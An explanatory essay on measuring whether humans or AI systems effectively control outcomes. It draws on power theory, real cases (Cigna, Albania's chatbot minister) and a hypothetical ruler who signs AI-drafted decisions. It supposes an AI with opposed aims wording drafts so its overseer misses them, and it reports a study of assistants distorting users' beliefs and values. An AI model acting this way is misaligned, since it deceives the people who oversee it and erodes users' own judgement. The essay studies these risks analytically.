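# How to Tell Whether Humans or AI Systems Are in Control

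## What does it mean to control an outcome?

To control an outcome is to be able to make it come out one way when it could have come out another. The question of who has this ability arises when one party acts for another. Historians ask it about kings and their ministers, and company lawyers ask it about shareholders and managers. It now also arises when an AI system drafts a letter or ranks applicants and a person signs. The signature shows that the person had the right to decide, but it doesn't necessarily show that they made the decision.

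Control, authority, influence and responsibility can belong to four different parties at once, though everyday speech treats them as near-synonyms. Suppose a freighter is entering a harbour that its captain has never seen, and a local pilot gives the steering orders. Those orders settle where the ship goes, so the pilot has *effective control*, the capacity that in fact settles an outcome, whoever has the right to decide it. The captain keeps legal command and so has *nominal control*, the recognised right or role of deciding, whether or not it settles anything. An official in the port office chose the berth that morning, which ruled out one of the approaches. The official has *influence*, because that choice made some difference to the route without fixing it. The company that owns the ship has *responsibility* for the damage if the ship hits the quay, meaning that it may rightly be blamed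 or held liable. The company is also the *principal*, the party on whose behalf someone does the task, and the pilot is its *delegate*.

Influencing an outcome, determining it and being responsible for it do not always go together. A four-year-old who unplugs a freezer determines what happens to the food but isn't to blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's crash on a road the employer didn't choose. A voter in an election decided by 40,000 votes has only influence. Sometimes a harm occurs and nobody seems to deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

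### Power and recognised rule

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished power from rule (*Herrschaft*). He defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will within a social relationship even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. A bank robber with a gun has power over the clerk in this sense. Rule is narrower, and means the chance that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A tax inspector has rule, since most people pay without any show of force. Stable rule usually rests on a belief that the ruler is entitled to it, because of enacted law, long custom or a leader's personal gifts.

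The difference matters for delegation because recognised rule attaches to an office. Suppose a secretary writes every order that a minister issues. The civil servants obey because the minister's name stands at the bottom, and their obedience is good evidence that they accept the minister's authority. It is no evidence at all about who chose the content. (Economists have a theory of formal and real authority that explains the split by who holds the information.)

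Weber's definitions do not supply a measure. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, offered one in *The Concept of Power* (1957). The political scientist William Riker restated it alongside four rival definitions, and Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, gives Dahl's idea as follows: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The formula compares two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x when A performs some act w, such as giving an order, and let p₂ be the probability that B does x when A does not. The amount of A's power is then

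M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose that an inspectorate closes a polluting plant with probability 0.9 if the minister orders it and 0.3 if she does not. Her power over the inspectorate in this matter, M, is the difference, 0.6. Now suppose that the inspectors have already decided to close the plant, with or without her order. Both probabilities are then 1 and M is 0, so she has no power over them even though they obey her every time. If M were 1, her order alone would determine what they did, while values between 0 and 1 measure influence. M can also be negative, if the inspectors do the opposite of what she orders out of spite. Riker points out that this still gives her a kind of power if she knows about it, because she can order the reverse of what she wants.

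The difficulty is in estimating p₂. On any one occasion the minister either gives the order or does not, so an observer sees what happens in one case and has to estimate what would have happened in the other from similar occasions or from what is known of the inspectors' reasons. This is a large part of why effective control is hard to detect.

Dahl's measure concerns power over a person, but someone may instead want power over an outcome. Riker illustrates the difference with a group of three whose members have equal chances to affect the outcome and no chance to affect one another. Dahl's measure, M, is zero for every pair, so no member has any power. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had instead defined a member's power as the share of all possible voting orders in which that member casts the deciding vote. If two votes out of three carry a motion, the second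 voter always decides. Each member is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a power of one third. Riker concluded that such definitions conflict, and that a more general formula would probably not reconcile them.

### Authority, ability and control in machines

Engineers faced a version of the same problem in cars and cockpits, where a task can pass between person and machine within seconds. In *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (2012), Frank Flemisch and colleagues distinguished four concepts: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means and skill to do something, and authority is permission to do it. Control is the power to influence a situation so that it develops or stays the way the controlling party prefers. In their account, ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives a party a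 reason to exercise it.

A party that is responsible for a task should also have the authority and the ability to control it. Highly automated driving can easily break this rule. For example, a car might steer itself on the motorway and hand back the wheel with two seconds' notice, while the law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver throughout. She has the authority to take over at any moment, but if she needs eight seconds to understand the traffic around her, she lacks the ability. For the last six of those seconds, she is responsible for a vehicle she cannot control. Reading the legal documents would not reveal this problem, because it depends on her reaction time.

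Adding ability is useful because it identifies one way a person can have control in name only. Weber's recognised ruler and the driver may both have an undisputed right to control an outcome, but whether that right has any effect depends on attention, time and skill.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent definition of control. It defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. The paper criticizes writers on "loss of control" to AI for rarely defining control before describing its loss.

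Each qualification in the definition excludes something. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because winning by chance is not reliable. A plan to travel faster than light is excluded because its goal is unattainable. The definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That is sensible for a concept meant to cover both a petrochemical plant and a school class, but it means the definition alone does not determine whether nine successes in ten are enough.

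Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to pursue that goal. The two may overlap, as when a teacher is part of her own method of teaching. An entity needs four things to be in control, and their example of an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C can illustrate them. First, someone must be able to set the goal and change it, for instance when the building is empty in August. Second, there must be a working control loop that continually senses, decides and intervenes, here using a thermometer, a switching rule and a heater. Third, the system must have *requisite variety*, the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. A heater that can warm the room to 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature is sufficient when it is 5°C outside, but at 0°C it can only reach 15°C, which is too cold, however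 good the thermometer is. Fourth, the goals of the parts must align with the goal of the whole. If the ventilation team leaves the windows open to cut its electricity bill, the room will be cold even if the loop works perfectly.

On this view, the thermostat itself is not in control because it sets no goals, but an AI system might be. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat AI systems as entities if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, even if they are not conscious, just as one can speak of what a corporation wants.

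Control is therefore relative to who has it and at what level. Their example is a delivery company. The company sets the routes and deadlines, and each driver decides how to drive the truck and hand over the parcels. If a truck breaks down, the driver loses control of that journey, but the company may keep control of its deliveries because it can send another truck. So the question "are humans in control?" needs to specify which humans, and of what.

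Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that control over a social system such as a state or a market is a fantasy, because the system can only be "perturbed" from outside and never commanded. Chin and colleagues answer that the proposed alternative, watching how a system works and then shaping its conditions, is close to what they mean by control. That seems right as far as it goes. Even if nobody can dictate every move in politics, someone may still be able to reliably bring about a chosen result, and asking who is in control would be pointless only if nobody could.

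### Control over an AI system and control over what one cares about

Riker's distinction between power over people and power over outcomes also appears in debates about AI. Official definitions mostly concern control over the machine. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, describes general-purpose systems that start operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

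Chin and colleagues focus on the outcomes people want from AI systems, such as a reliable supply of food. People can control an AI system without controlling the outcome. For example, a ministry may be able to switch off the system that schedules grain shipments but be unable to feed the cities without it, because the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Conversely, people who cannot direct a system's individual moves may still reliably get what they want, if the surrounding institutions constrain the system well. People can also lose control of an outcome without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped by AI-generated evidence, which would fail at their goal of sorting true from false even if no AI system were running them.

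Which meaning to use depends on the question. Someone worried about a system that copies itself to other computers needs the first. Someone asking whether people still decide the outcomes that matter to them needs the second, and for that question the ability to shut down a machine is only one piece of evidence.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, that control has several dimensions, including whether it is direct or indirect and whether it is robust. A driver controls a car directly, and a passenger who tells the driver where to turn controls it indirectly. Control is robust if it would survive a change in circumstances. The passenger would lose control if the driver stopped listening, so reaching the right address without trouble does not show how robust that control was. Nyholm also questioned whether more control is always better, which is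 a separate issue from who has it. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case, so some forms of control over AI systems might also be bad.

### A doctor's signature and a minister without a signature

Official titles can reveal little about who controls an outcome. The American health insurer Cigna used a program that flagged claims when the test and diagnosis were not on a list of approved pairings. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that company doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches, more than 300,000 of them in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the program sped up payment for routine tests. If the reported timing is right, the doctors had nominal control but no time to judge any one claim. The program was not necessarily in control either, because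 it applied a list that people at Cigna had drawn up, and the refusals followed from the choices those people had made.

Albania made the opposite arrangement. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot from the state's online services portal, as a virtual minister in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (El País, 2026) reports that he also said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. The decrees appointing the government are consistent with that statement. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes the decree that appointed Rama, which makes the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the ministry. The decree that names the other ministers omits Diella. The Albanian Government's own list of the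 cabinet includes the same clause about Rama. Diella therefore has the title of minister but does not have even nominal legal control.

Its effect on tenders is also hard to find. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that, since joining the cabinet, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has described the use of AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year. A year after the appointment, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) described an office run by the state's information technology agency, with no staff or budget of its own, and said the office's role in tenders remained unclear. Anti-corruption prosecutors have put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit,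 u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* reports that Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts and that no court has convicted the accused.

Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement beside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying at the same time that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". None of this shows who decides Albanian tenders, but it counts strongly against the idea that the chatbot decides them because it has the title of minister. The opposition asked at the outset whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

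### The signing ruler

The facts of real cases are disputed, so it helps to have an invented one. The *signing ruler* is a head of government. An AI system built by a private firm drafts 100 decisions a year for her. She signs 95 unchanged and alters 5. At the end of the year, 90 of the 100 outcomes match her wishes. She chose the general aim of the decisions, and the firm wrote the system's instructions. She may dismiss the system by decree at any time.

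Much of the vocabulary applies to her easily. She is the principal and the system is her delegate. She has nominal control, since no draft becomes a decision until she signs it. She, the firm and the system all have influence. Citizens harmed by a decision would have good grounds for blaming her, though perhaps not her alone. Whether she has effective control, as Chin and colleagues define it, depends on facts that are missing. She set a goal, but the firm supplied the instructions that turn it into drafts. If the system also supplies her reports on how last year's decisions turned out, every stage of the control loop may depend on it. She altered 5 drafts, and it is unclear whether her office could alter 50 in a bad year. The firm also has goals, presumably including keeping the contract, and it may be reliably achieving them. She and the firm could both be in control, at different levels.

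We can apply each test of effective control to the ruler who signs the system's drafts, starting with the one she seems to pass most easily. Outcomes match what she wants in ninety cases out of a hundred, but that would be true whether she was getting her way or the system's drafts merely happened to suit her.

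## Is the one in control the one whose preferences are satisfied?

The simplest test of effective control is whether a party gets what it wants. The signing ruler gets the preferred outcome in 90 cases out of 100, but a slave could get his more often. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, describes a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's, so that he always gets what he wants although he may have no power.

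The American political scientist Jack Nagel avoided this problem in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) by requiring a causal link. On his definition, a person has power over an outcome if her preferences about it cause it, or would cause it if the occasion arose. The test is whether the outcome would change if her preferences changed and everything else stayed the same. The master would give the same orders if the slave came to hate them, so the slave has no power. Suppose the signing ruler wanted a higher fuel tax and the draft proposed one. If the draft would have proposed a lower tax had she wanted that, her preference helped cause the proposal, even if she never gave an order. The definition therefore also counts a principal as having power when delegates adjust in advance to what she would want.

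Nagel's condition is better than counting how often outcomes match preferences, but it is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same year if the ruler had wanted the opposite. Dahl's measure of power has the same problem.

### Luck and decisiveness

In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the British philosopher Brian Barry split a person's success into the part she would have had anyway and the part she owes to her own efforts. He called the probability of getting what you want without trying *luck*, and the increase in that probability if you do try *decisiveness*. So

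success = luck + decisiveness.

Suppose 85 of the 100 outcomes would have matched the ruler's wishes if she had signed every draft without looking. She corrected 5 of the system's 15 drafts that she didn't want and signed the other 10. Her luck is 0.85, her success is 0.90 and her decisiveness is 0.05.

Luck in this sense need not involve chance. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) illustrates Barry's idea with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful. Such luck can also end, as it did for the Taliban when their interests diverged from America's.

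Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, applied Barry's question to the European Parliament. They compared what the Parliament wanted from European laws with what it got, and used models of the legislative process to separate its power from its luck, meaning how close its position was to those of other EU actors. They found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, the procedure that requires its agreement to a law, but that it had also been lucky. Counting the laws it liked would not have separated its influence from its luck.

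The ruler's 0.05 depends on what counts as "not trying". Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, follow the usual practice in the study of voting, where a person has power over a decision if acting differently would have changed it. The ruler could have blocked any of the 100 drafts by refusing to sign it, so by this measure she had power over all 100 decisions. Barry's figure is much lower because it compares her actual year with one in which she signs everything blindly. Van den Brink and Steffen point out that Barry used "decisiveness" in both senses, first for the gain from trying and later for having the deciding vote.

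Their model of voting also assumes that people who act choose the action that fits their wishes. The ruler broke that assumption the ten times she signed decisions she didn't want. She succeeded 100 times if success means that the outcome matches her action, and 90 times if it means that the outcome matches her desire.

Scholars disagree about whether the ability to refuse counts as power if someone would never use it. Braham and Manfred Holler argue in a joint chapter that a person's power lies only in the actions open to her, regardless of which she would prefer to take. In one example they discuss, there are three players, and A can pass a measure with the support of either B or C. B and C can each cast a deciding vote in some coalitions, so a standard index gives them a quarter each and A three quarters. But A can offer B almost nothing, because B knows that A can turn to C. Stefan Napel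 and Mika Widgrén, who had used this example, replied in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that a player's power also depends on how the players value the outcomes. The signing ruler is like B if rejecting the drafts would leave her with no decisions at all. She can refuse, but that would leave her worse off than accepting most bad drafts.

### If the system's aims were opposed to hers

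Barry held that a person's power depends on how much opposition she can overcome, not on whether she is decisive in a single year. She has more power the wider the range of unfavourable preferences among other people within which she is still decisive. The political scientist Keith Dowding built on this. In the passage that Lukes and Haglund quote, he defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that are the same as the actual one except for the preferences of all other actors. When other people change their minds, a person's luck and decisiveness change, but her power stays the same, because the definition covers every set of preferences that other people might have.

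For the ruler, the important other actor is the AI system. Suppose its aims came to differ from hers, so that fewer drafts suited her. What she would still get depends on why she corrected only 5 of the 15 unwelcome drafts. She may have time to rewrite only five a year, or she may read everything but spot only one problem in three. The table shows how many outcomes out of 100 would match her wishes under each explanation.

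| Drafts that suit her | If she can correct five a year | If she corrects one unwelcome draft in three |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 | 55 | 67 |
| 0 | 5 | 33 |

Under both explanations, she gets 90 preferred outcomes in the actual year. If the system's aims were wholly opposed to hers, she would get 5 under one explanation and 33 under the other. Weighting the three rows equally gives an average power of about 0.50 or 0.63, but equal weights are arbitrary, and Dowding's formula does not specify any others.

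Both columns may also be wrong. A ruler who saw dozens of bad drafts might become alarmed and read all of them closely, and she would then get far more than 33. But a system with opposed aims might word its drafts to look like what she wanted, and she would catch fewer. We can't tell from one good year which of these would happen. Even in the more favorable column, she gets only about a third of what she wants once the system stops agreeing with her, so most of her 90 matches depend on its continuing to agree.

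### Agreement that is no accident

Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. He calls people *systematically lucky* if the structure of society regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is the owners of capital. Governments that want to win the next election avoid policies that would scare off investment, so the owners often get what they want without lobbying. He accepts that owners may also be powerful, and thinks this is an empirical question that depends on whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests.

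In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) defended his account of power against Barry, arguing that his definitions produced fewer anomalies than Barry's and gave empirical research a better foundation. Barry (2003) replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that only "ad hoc and arbitrary limitations" on the meaning of power could support the claim that capitalists collectively have no power over governments.

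Lukes and Haglund object to the idea of systematic luck. A single match between someone's interests and an outcome may be luck, like a lottery win, but a match that recurs year after year needs an explanation, which they think is usually that unequal power keeps reproducing itself. They also argue that the word "luck" makes inequality look like fate, when comparisons between countries, including Scandinavian ones, show that political choices determine how much power the owners of capital have.

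The objectors are right that the agreement is very unlikely to be chance. If each of the ruler's 100 decisions had two options and the system chose between them by tossing a coin, the probability that 85 or more drafts would suit her would be less than one in a trillion. But Dowding never claimed that systematic luck was chance, and he admitted that the phrase was odd. The remaining objection is that Barry's definition of luck covers the fact of agreement but not its cause. The firm may have trained the system on her past decisions, in which case her wishes are among the causes of the drafts and Nagel would count the agreement as her power. The firm's managers may simply belong to her party, in which case she is lucky in Barry's sense. She may also have come to want what the drafts propose.

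In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, one party wins an open conflict. In the second, one party controls the agenda, so some disputes never come up for decision. In the third, power shapes what people believe and want, so they comply without visible conflict. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, where miners who had once fought the mine owners eventually acquiesced. In the later years, counting satisfied preferences would have revealed little wrong there. Lukes and Haglund add that nobody has to intend this effect, which matters for AI because a system could change its users' wishes without aiming to.

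Suppose the ruler writes down in January what she wants in each of the 100 cases, before she sees any drafts. The drafts match 60 of these wishes. After she reads them, they match 85, because her view has moved towards the draft in 25 cases. Her luck is 0.60 measured against her January wishes and 0.85 against her later ones. The gap alone doesn't prove that the system has taken over her judgement, since a good human adviser would change her mind too. It matters whether she could follow and check the reasons that moved her. Lukes and Haglund acknowledge that it is difficult to know when someone's wants are their own. Looking for hidden domination also risks finding it everywhere. They mention the sceptic James Scott, who argued that people who seem to accept their subordination usually resist it in disguised ways.

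### Whose judgements are they?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in about 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. Or her beliefs and values might stay intact, but the public comment she asks the assistant to draft might misstate her position. The pressure on her values is an instance of Lukes's third dimension, and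 the comment resembles the ten drafts that the ruler signed against her own wishes.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A smaller AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "mild" covers someone who occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, and "severe" covers someone who systematically hands over her moral judgement. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" instead of "severe" would still be within one level.

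Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on society and culture and on health, and less than 1 percent of those on software development.

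Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They found none for value judgements, but their method could hardly have detected any, because people don't complain about changes in their values that they haven't noticed. For this reason and others, they think their figures are probably a lower bound.

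Users' own ratings bear most directly on whether satisfied preferences show who is in control. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that did not fit their values and often came to regret it. Users' approval is therefore poor evidence that their judgement was still their own.

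The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, since the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study covers one company's assistant, Sharma and McCain worked for that company, and the company's own models assessed the conversations. It looked at single conversations, so it could not follow anyone's views over months. It doesn't treat all deference as a loss, since a person can reasonably follow advice. The study is evidence that AI systems sometimes shape the preferences by which their users then judge them, at a low rate in everyday use, but it doesn't give a rate for officials who read a system's drafts every day.

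### Reading wants from behaviour

All these calculations assume that someone knows what the ruler wants. Her actions are the obvious evidence of this, but they can mislead, as an example from Braham shows. A robber points a gun at a man and demands his money or his life. The man refuses, and the robber kills him. An economist who infers preferences directly from choices would have to conclude that the man got what he wanted. He might have, if he was terminally ill and wished to die, but more probably he thought the robber was bluffing.

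Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy*, π, which gives her action in every possible situation. Two things produce it: a *reward function*, R, which records what she wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns wants into actions, with whatever mistakes she tends to make. So

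p(R) = π.

An observer can at best learn the policy π and must infer p and R from it, but many different pairs give the same policy. Suppose the ruler signs every draft on fuel tax. She may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she signs. She may have no wishes about fuel tax and sign whatever arrives. Or she may want the opposite of each draft and be perfectly irrational, always choosing what serves her worst. Watching her for longer does not help, because all three pairs predict that she will sign in every situation.

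Preferring the simplest explanation would probably tend to steer the observer away from the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length K of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. A few extra lines turn a program for π into any of these odd pairs, such as a planner that always follows π with a reward of zero. So K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is a small constant. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner p on the reward R reproduces π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c′ for another constant c′. The odd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. The true account of a human being, with her particular biases and lapses of attention, is probably more complicated than that.

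To get further, an observer has to assume something about when people act rationally. Such assumptions are often reasonable. We assume that the man facing the robber wanted to live, and that a ruler who signs a 200-page draft in ten seconds hasn't weighed it. But the record of behaviour doesn't supply these assumptions, and the test of satisfied preferences depends on them. If we treat every signature as proof that the ruler wants what she signs, all 100 outcomes match her preferences and she appears to be in complete control. If we don't count hurried signatures as evidence, the number of matches may fall well below 90. What she wrote down before she read the drafts is better evidence than her signature, but using it still requires assuming that she wrote what she meant.

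The calculation with opposed aims also requires the AI system's preferences. A shared rough sense of how people err helps them guess one another's wishes, but it is much less clear that the same assumptions hold for a machine. When the system writes a draft that the ruler dislikes, it may be pursuing its own aim or trying to serve hers and making a mistake, and we can't tell which from the draft alone.

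## Can someone be in control without ever intervening?

Suppose that in the following year the signing ruler alters none of the 100 drafts. The system may have learned what she strikes out and stopped proposing it, in which case her preferences shape the drafts more even though she edits them less. Or she may have stopped reading them. Her signatures would look the same in both cases. This is *observational equivalence*, where two explanations, here control and its absence, predict the same visible behaviour.

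### Why influence can leave no trace

The Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich argued in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) that most influence changes what people do without any outward sign, because they work out beforehand how the influential party would react. He called this the *rule of anticipated reactions*.

Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When someone asked Crowe how much public opinion affected foreign policy, he replied that it had forced the Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe badly underestimated the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how voters and Parliament would react to each move, and they dropped plans that would have provoked a reversal. Friedrich traced Britain's hesitation before the First World War to the same habit. The foreign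 secretary, Lord Grey, believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia.

Friedrich's rule starts from a visible event, the reversal of a decision. If an observer can trace even one reversal to a person or group, that person or group probably influenced the surrounding decisions too. The Venezuela affair gave officials a reason to expect trouble. But one reversal doesn't show how far the influence reaches, since officials who feared the public over Venezuela might have ignored it over a fishing treaty. Friedrich also claimed only to show influence, which is less than control.

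Dahl's measure of power, M, misses this kind of influence. If the inspectors closed the polluting plant before the minister gave any order, because they expected her to dismiss them otherwise, M would be 0, the same as if they had not considered her at all. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl required a positive act by the powerful party, which excludes anticipated reactions.

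The American social scientist Herbert Simon took up this problem in *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953). He treated influence as a one-way causal relation, in which a change in A's behaviour produces a change in B's. The obvious evidence of influence is that A acts before B. But when B anticipates A's reaction, B acts first and A has nothing to object to, so that evidence is missing. Someone who counted visible actions might even conclude that A follows B, since A keeps approving B's proposals. The cause is B's expectation, so the observer has to find out what B expects and whether that expectation depends on what A would really do.

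### A runaway agency?

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising to children. By 1979 the press was treating it as out of control. The Senate held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rules on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. The usual explanation was that Congress hadn't been watching. It had held few hearings and had reviewed the agency's budgets and appointments only briefly.

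In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the economists Weingast and Moran argued that congressional committees may hold few hearings because they already control the agencies they oversee. Committees can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and have their staff keep informal watch. They reserve hearings for punishing agencies that misbehave. If the threat works, they rarely need to carry it out, so few hearings could mean either firm control or neglect.

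A commentary from AIER, an American economic research institute, illustrates the argument with nuclear weapons, which have constrained international relations since 1945 without anyone using them in combat. The comparison shows that a threat can work without being carried out. But the commentary also treats the lack of use as evidence of the weapons' power, which goes too far, because a country that nobody wants to attack will not use its weapons either.

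Weingast and Moran accepted that they needed other evidence. They measured the views of senators on the subcommittee that oversaw the FTC, using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

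After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six. Only two of the six had served on it before, and average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran interpret the clash of 1979 as a new subcommittee reversing the old one's policies.

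This was close to an experiment in changing the principal's wishes, and the delegate did not promptly follow. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to the many proceedings already under way, and perhaps to the FTC's new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, being too attached to the old policy. He had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the law he now enforced. Their regressions stop in 1976, so they don't test the prediction that Truth-in-Lending cases would fall sharply after the turnover. The sanctions show that Congress could stop the agency. But an agency that complied mainly out of fear would have paid close attention to the new members, so the clash suggests that it had agreed with the old ones. The earlier correlation is better evidence of control, though national enthusiasm for consumer protection might have influenced both the senators' ratings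 and the agency's cases.

Later that year, *Regulation*, the magazine that had published the article, printed two objections in its letters column, "Politics and Economic Inefficiency." Paul Chassy, of Catholic University's law school, argued that consumer cases had fallen because the FTC was writing general rules instead of suing companies one at a time. If so, a falling caseload was a poor sign of obedience, and Chassy added that Congress had, if anything, wanted more cases. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, author of a book on the FTC, objected that the study left out the House of Representatives, and that business lobbying and public distrust of regulation had grown at the time of the turnover. He agreed that Congress had left the agency alone because it was satisfied. Weingast and Moran welcomed this point in their reply and said that bureaucrats could be as inventive as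 they liked, since only the initiatives that pleased congressional constituents would survive.

### Possible control and actual control

The political scientist Terry Moe attacked the whole approach in *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy* (1987). His central objection, according to anonymous student notes on the article (Wikisum's *Moe*), was that the theory assumes that Congress has control and then illustrates how that control might work, which proves only that control is possible. Members of Congress care about re-election and have little reason to correct an agency that drifts on matters voters ignore. Their threats are also weak, because cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too feebly will weaken enforcement further, new legislation is hard to pass, and the president chooses the appointees.

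Moe also thought that Weingast and Moran had credited the wrong principal. On his account, the FTC had long given jobs to political friends until the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a critical report. President Nixon then appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the people hired this way and made the agency active, over the resistance of many in Congress. An agency can therefore satisfy a Senate subcommittee while responding to the White House. Bendor and Moe (1985) had already described agencies as continually interacting with many politicians and interest groups. Later work by Clinton and his co-authors (2014) supports Moe's concern about multiple principals. They found that the more committees oversee an agency, the less influence Congress has over its policy compared with the president.

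*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), the fuller version of the FTC study, tests the assumption that agencies act independently of the legislature against the assumption that Congress controls them. Moe's objections suggest why evidence against independence is not enough to establish congressional control. An agency may respond to Congress on the few issues that voters notice, respond to the president on others, and do as it likes on the rest.

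The premise that congressional oversight was rare may also need revising. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, counted a wider range of actions as oversight and concluded that Congress oversees the executive much more often than scholars had thought. If that was true of the FTC in the 1970s, there would be less inaction to explain.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

A principal who rarely checks on an agent may still expect to hear about problems. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress preferred one form of oversight, which scholars had mistaken for neglect. In *police patrols*, Congress itself examines what agencies do, for instance by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With *fire alarms*, the form it prefers, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies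 and complain. Fire alarms take less work for Congress because other people do the watching. An agency that expects complaints also has reason to avoid causing them, which is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions.

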